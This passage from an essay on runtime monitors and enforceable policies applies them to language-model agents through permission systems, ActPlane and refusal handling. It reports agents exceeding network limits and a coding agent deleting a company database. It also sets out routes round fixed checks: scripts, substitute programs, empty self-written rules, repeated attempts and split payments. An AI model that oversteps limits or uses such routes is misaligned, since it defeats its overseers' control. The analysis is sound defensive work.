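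*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this into a general test by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a three-minute ban on logging in after a failed attempt, because it can block the login, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must be answered within three minutes, because that rule is broken when time runs out, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

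The rinse line puts the tank in the same position. The monitor can close the main inlet, but it can only detect the rise from the rinse line, not stop it. No trip point, however low, can guarantee that the level stays below 100. A better rule in the existing monitor would not help, but engineers could disconnect the rinse line or put a second monitor on it.

A monitor can also act too late. Könighofer and colleagues note that many enforcement methods step in only when the next action would break the rule. This works for a program that stops instantly, but the tank keeps filling for a minute after the monitor trips. Its monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than "stay below 100", so that it acts while the overflow is still avoidable.

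### What a monitor gains by editing actions

Many monitors can do more than stop the system. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can suppress an action or insert one of their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the system continues as if they had been carried out, then release them only when the whole series has become acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

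Suppose a company requires an audit record for any series of payments. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either allow the first payment without a record or stop an agent that might have written one later. A monitor that can edit actions can hold the payments until the agent writes the record, so no payment leaves the company without one.

The rules such a monitor can enforce include what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if the endless runs that obey it are exactly those that keep returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. The monitor releases the actions it has been holding at each of those points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some progress properties, including the rule about audits.

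The rule that an agent must eventually release every resource it takes does not qualify once there are two or more resources. The agent could always take a new resource before releasing the previous one, so it might never be without one. The monitor would then never reach a point where it could let the withheld actions through, even though the agent eventually released every resource.

Holding back an action also requires that nothing outside depends on it yet. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees the reply, because no reply comes until the email is sent. Physical actions have the same problem, because holding back 5 points of inflow and releasing them later changes what happens in the tank. Editing therefore helps most with software, where many actions can be reversed until someone commits them.

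An installed monitor can do only what its makers designed it to do, but engineers can build a separate device that holds commands before they reach the monitor. After the device releases a command, the command must still pass the monitor.

### Language-model agents under fixed rules

A company that adds a language-model agent to its computer network usually has fixed safeguards already. Permissions determine which files and programs an account may use, network filters limit connections, and rule engines check requests against written conditions. These safeguards are stronger than telling the agent what not to do. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that control requires a check that can refuse an action, rather than an instruction to be careful.

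*Agentao* (2026) describes a typical permission system for agents. The system decides whether to allow an action, ask a person or deny it, based on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force. It applies some basic safety checks before all other rules, so a general permission cannot overrule them.

These rules name particular operations, but other operations may cause the same harm. Schneider noted this problem long before language models. A rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. A person who uses a computer for ordinary work may never come across the ways the author missed. An agent that writes its own programs might find one by accident, and a hostile agent would look for them.

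*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must run its tests before it commits a change. A monitor that checks only the agent's direct commands misses a commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. *ActPlane* therefore enforces its rules in the operating system, which handles scripts' actions as well as the agent's. This comes closer to meeting Anderson's condition that the system must always invoke the monitor.

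A rule against one operation can miss another that has the same effect. For example, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against the standard program for committing changes would not cover a different program that did the same job. The operating system would still register that program's network connections and file changes, so a rule about those could apply.

Engineers can make a rule harder to avoid by placing it where all the routes meet, such as at the network's only exit, but less context is available there. A filter at the exit can block every connection to an unknown address, but it may not be able to tell a harmless upload from a leak, in which case it must block both or allow both.

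Many rules can't be fixed in advance. Zheng and colleagues studied the written instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. Of these, 1,127 were about something software could observe, but only about a quarter of those named the exact commands or files. The rest depended on the project or the current task, such as "run the full test suite". By these figures, engineers could turn only about 22 percent of all the rules directly into fixed checks. A language model did most of the classification, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

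In *ActPlane*, Zheng and colleagues let the agent write some of its own rules. They say that rules loaded before the agent starts remain in force even if an attacker controls the agent. The agent's own rules protect only against its honest mistakes, because a hostile agent can write rules that forbid nothing.

A fixed rule also depends on the information it receives. *ActGov* (2026) describes a rule engine that checks each tool call, but a language model supplies some of the facts it checks, such as where a value in the call came from. The model supplies only these facts and doesn't judge whether the action is safe. An attacker who caused the model to give a wrong answer could still cause the rule engine to make the wrong decision, much as a false level reading can with the tank's monitor.

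A rule that always gives the same answer for the same input can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that its rules are an executable specification and that its tests do not show that the rules cover every tool or workflow.

### Results of rule enforcement

Researchers have proposed many enforcement systems since 2025. For example, *AgentSpec* lets people write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, and *Progent* restricts an agent's tool calls. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), such systems usually come with their own benchmarks, which makes them hard to compare.

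Zheng and colleagues report that *ActPlane* resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as four alternatives, including filters on the agent's instructions and on its tool calls. It slowed the agent's work by 1.9 percent. In a separate test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it.

The 74 percent is a measured rate, so it holds only for agents that behave like those in the test. A hostile agent would concentrate on the remaining 26 percent. Rules loaded beforehand give a stronger guarantee, but only for the operations they name.

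Fixed checks can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short programs that check a tool call against a database before the call takes effect. In some cases, these checks raised the share of completed tasks because they blocked forbidden database changes that could have made it impossible for the agent to succeed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found no significant effect from its checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

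These results need not contradict each other. A check can improve the outcome only by blocking a mistake the agent would otherwise have made. If the agent rarely makes that mistake, the check will have little measurable effect on ordinary tasks, but it may still matter if someone takes over the agent.

### What agents do after a refusal

A permission system often refuses an action by sending the agent a message, and the agent decides what to do next. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out. Their access worked, so the notice was the only obstacle. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped even when its instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check, treating the notice as more authoritative.

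This is encouraging, but the task was harmless and gave the agent little reason to continue. The result also covers only agents that comply by choice, so it does not apply to one that an attacker has taken over.

Refusals are common in ordinary work, and designers have to decide how the agent should respond. *AC4A* (2026) offers several settings, including one where the agent asks the user for the missing permission and another where a language model automatically creates permissions until the refused action succeeds. *AC4A* warns that attackers could manipulate that model. Under the automatic setting, the permission system hardly limits a hostile agent.

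How much a refusal explains also matters. Zheng and colleagues found that agents cope badly with unexplained errors, so *ActPlane* tells the agent which rule it broke and how to comply. *ActPlane* outperformed four alternatives, one of which also worked inside the operating system but gave no such explanations. *KAIJU* (2026), by contrast, reports only that a step failed. It argues that an agent can use the reasons for a refusal to work out where the limits lie and then rephrase its request or try another tool.

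Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of agents. An explanation helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it also gives a hostile agent useful information. Engineers who cannot change the monitor's messages can add or remove explanations with a small program placed between the monitor and the agent.

Limiting the number of attempts also helps. Suppose a rule catches all but one in 1,000 attempts at a forbidden effect, and each attempt is independent. An agent that keeps trying has an even chance of success after about 700 attempts. If the system cuts the agent off after three refusals, its chance is about 0.3 percent. An agent that learns from each refusal would have a better chance in both cases. The cutoff would also sometimes deny access to an honest agent because of a badly written rule.

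### How far fixed rules limit the damage

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded fixed network limits during a test and during training. It described these events in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August and in a further report in September.

Fixed rules can still be worth having even if agents sometimes get past them. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone cannot make agents safe and that the surrounding software has to enforce limits. They collected 52 incidents involving language models and agents, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's database when no changes were allowed. For each incident, they identified a safeguard outside the model that could have prevented or reduced the harm.

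The classification relies on judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and it includes no incidents after January 2026. But the main argument doesn't depend on the count. If an agent's account can spend at most $100 a day, the agent cannot lose more than $3,000 in 30 days, whatever its goal and even if nobody understands it.

However, the limit has to apply to the total effect. If the rule caps each payment at $100 but not the number of payments, an agent that makes 500 payments in a day can spend $50,000 without breaking it. If the company gives 500 agents an account each, they can spend the same amount by making one payment each. The rule may have been adequate for employees who made a few payments a week.

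Ng and colleagues also argue that when an agent exploits a gap in a formal rule, people can see the violation and fix the rule within hours, whereas a fault in a model's training may stay hidden. A fixed monitor loses most of this advantage because its rules can't be changed. Engineers have to close any gap the agent finds from outside the monitor, for example by removing one of the agent's tools or adding another filter.

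According to Schneider's theory, when several monitors each stop a system that is about to break a rule, together they enforce all the rules that each would enforce alone. Adding a filter therefore cannot weaken the old monitor's protection, as long as stopping is safe. If safety requires an action, such as opening a cooling line, the new filter could weaken that protection by blocking the action.

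A fixed monitor cannot make a hostile agent do its work, but it can prevent the agent from passing off unfinished work as complete. Ng and colleagues propose that the surrounding software should never accept a task as finished without evidence, such as the record of a successful test. This rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. Ng and colleagues found such a check documented in only two of the 12 publicly available agent systems they examined. The evidence must also come from somewhere the agent cannot alter, such as a separate level sensor when an agent reports that a tank is full.
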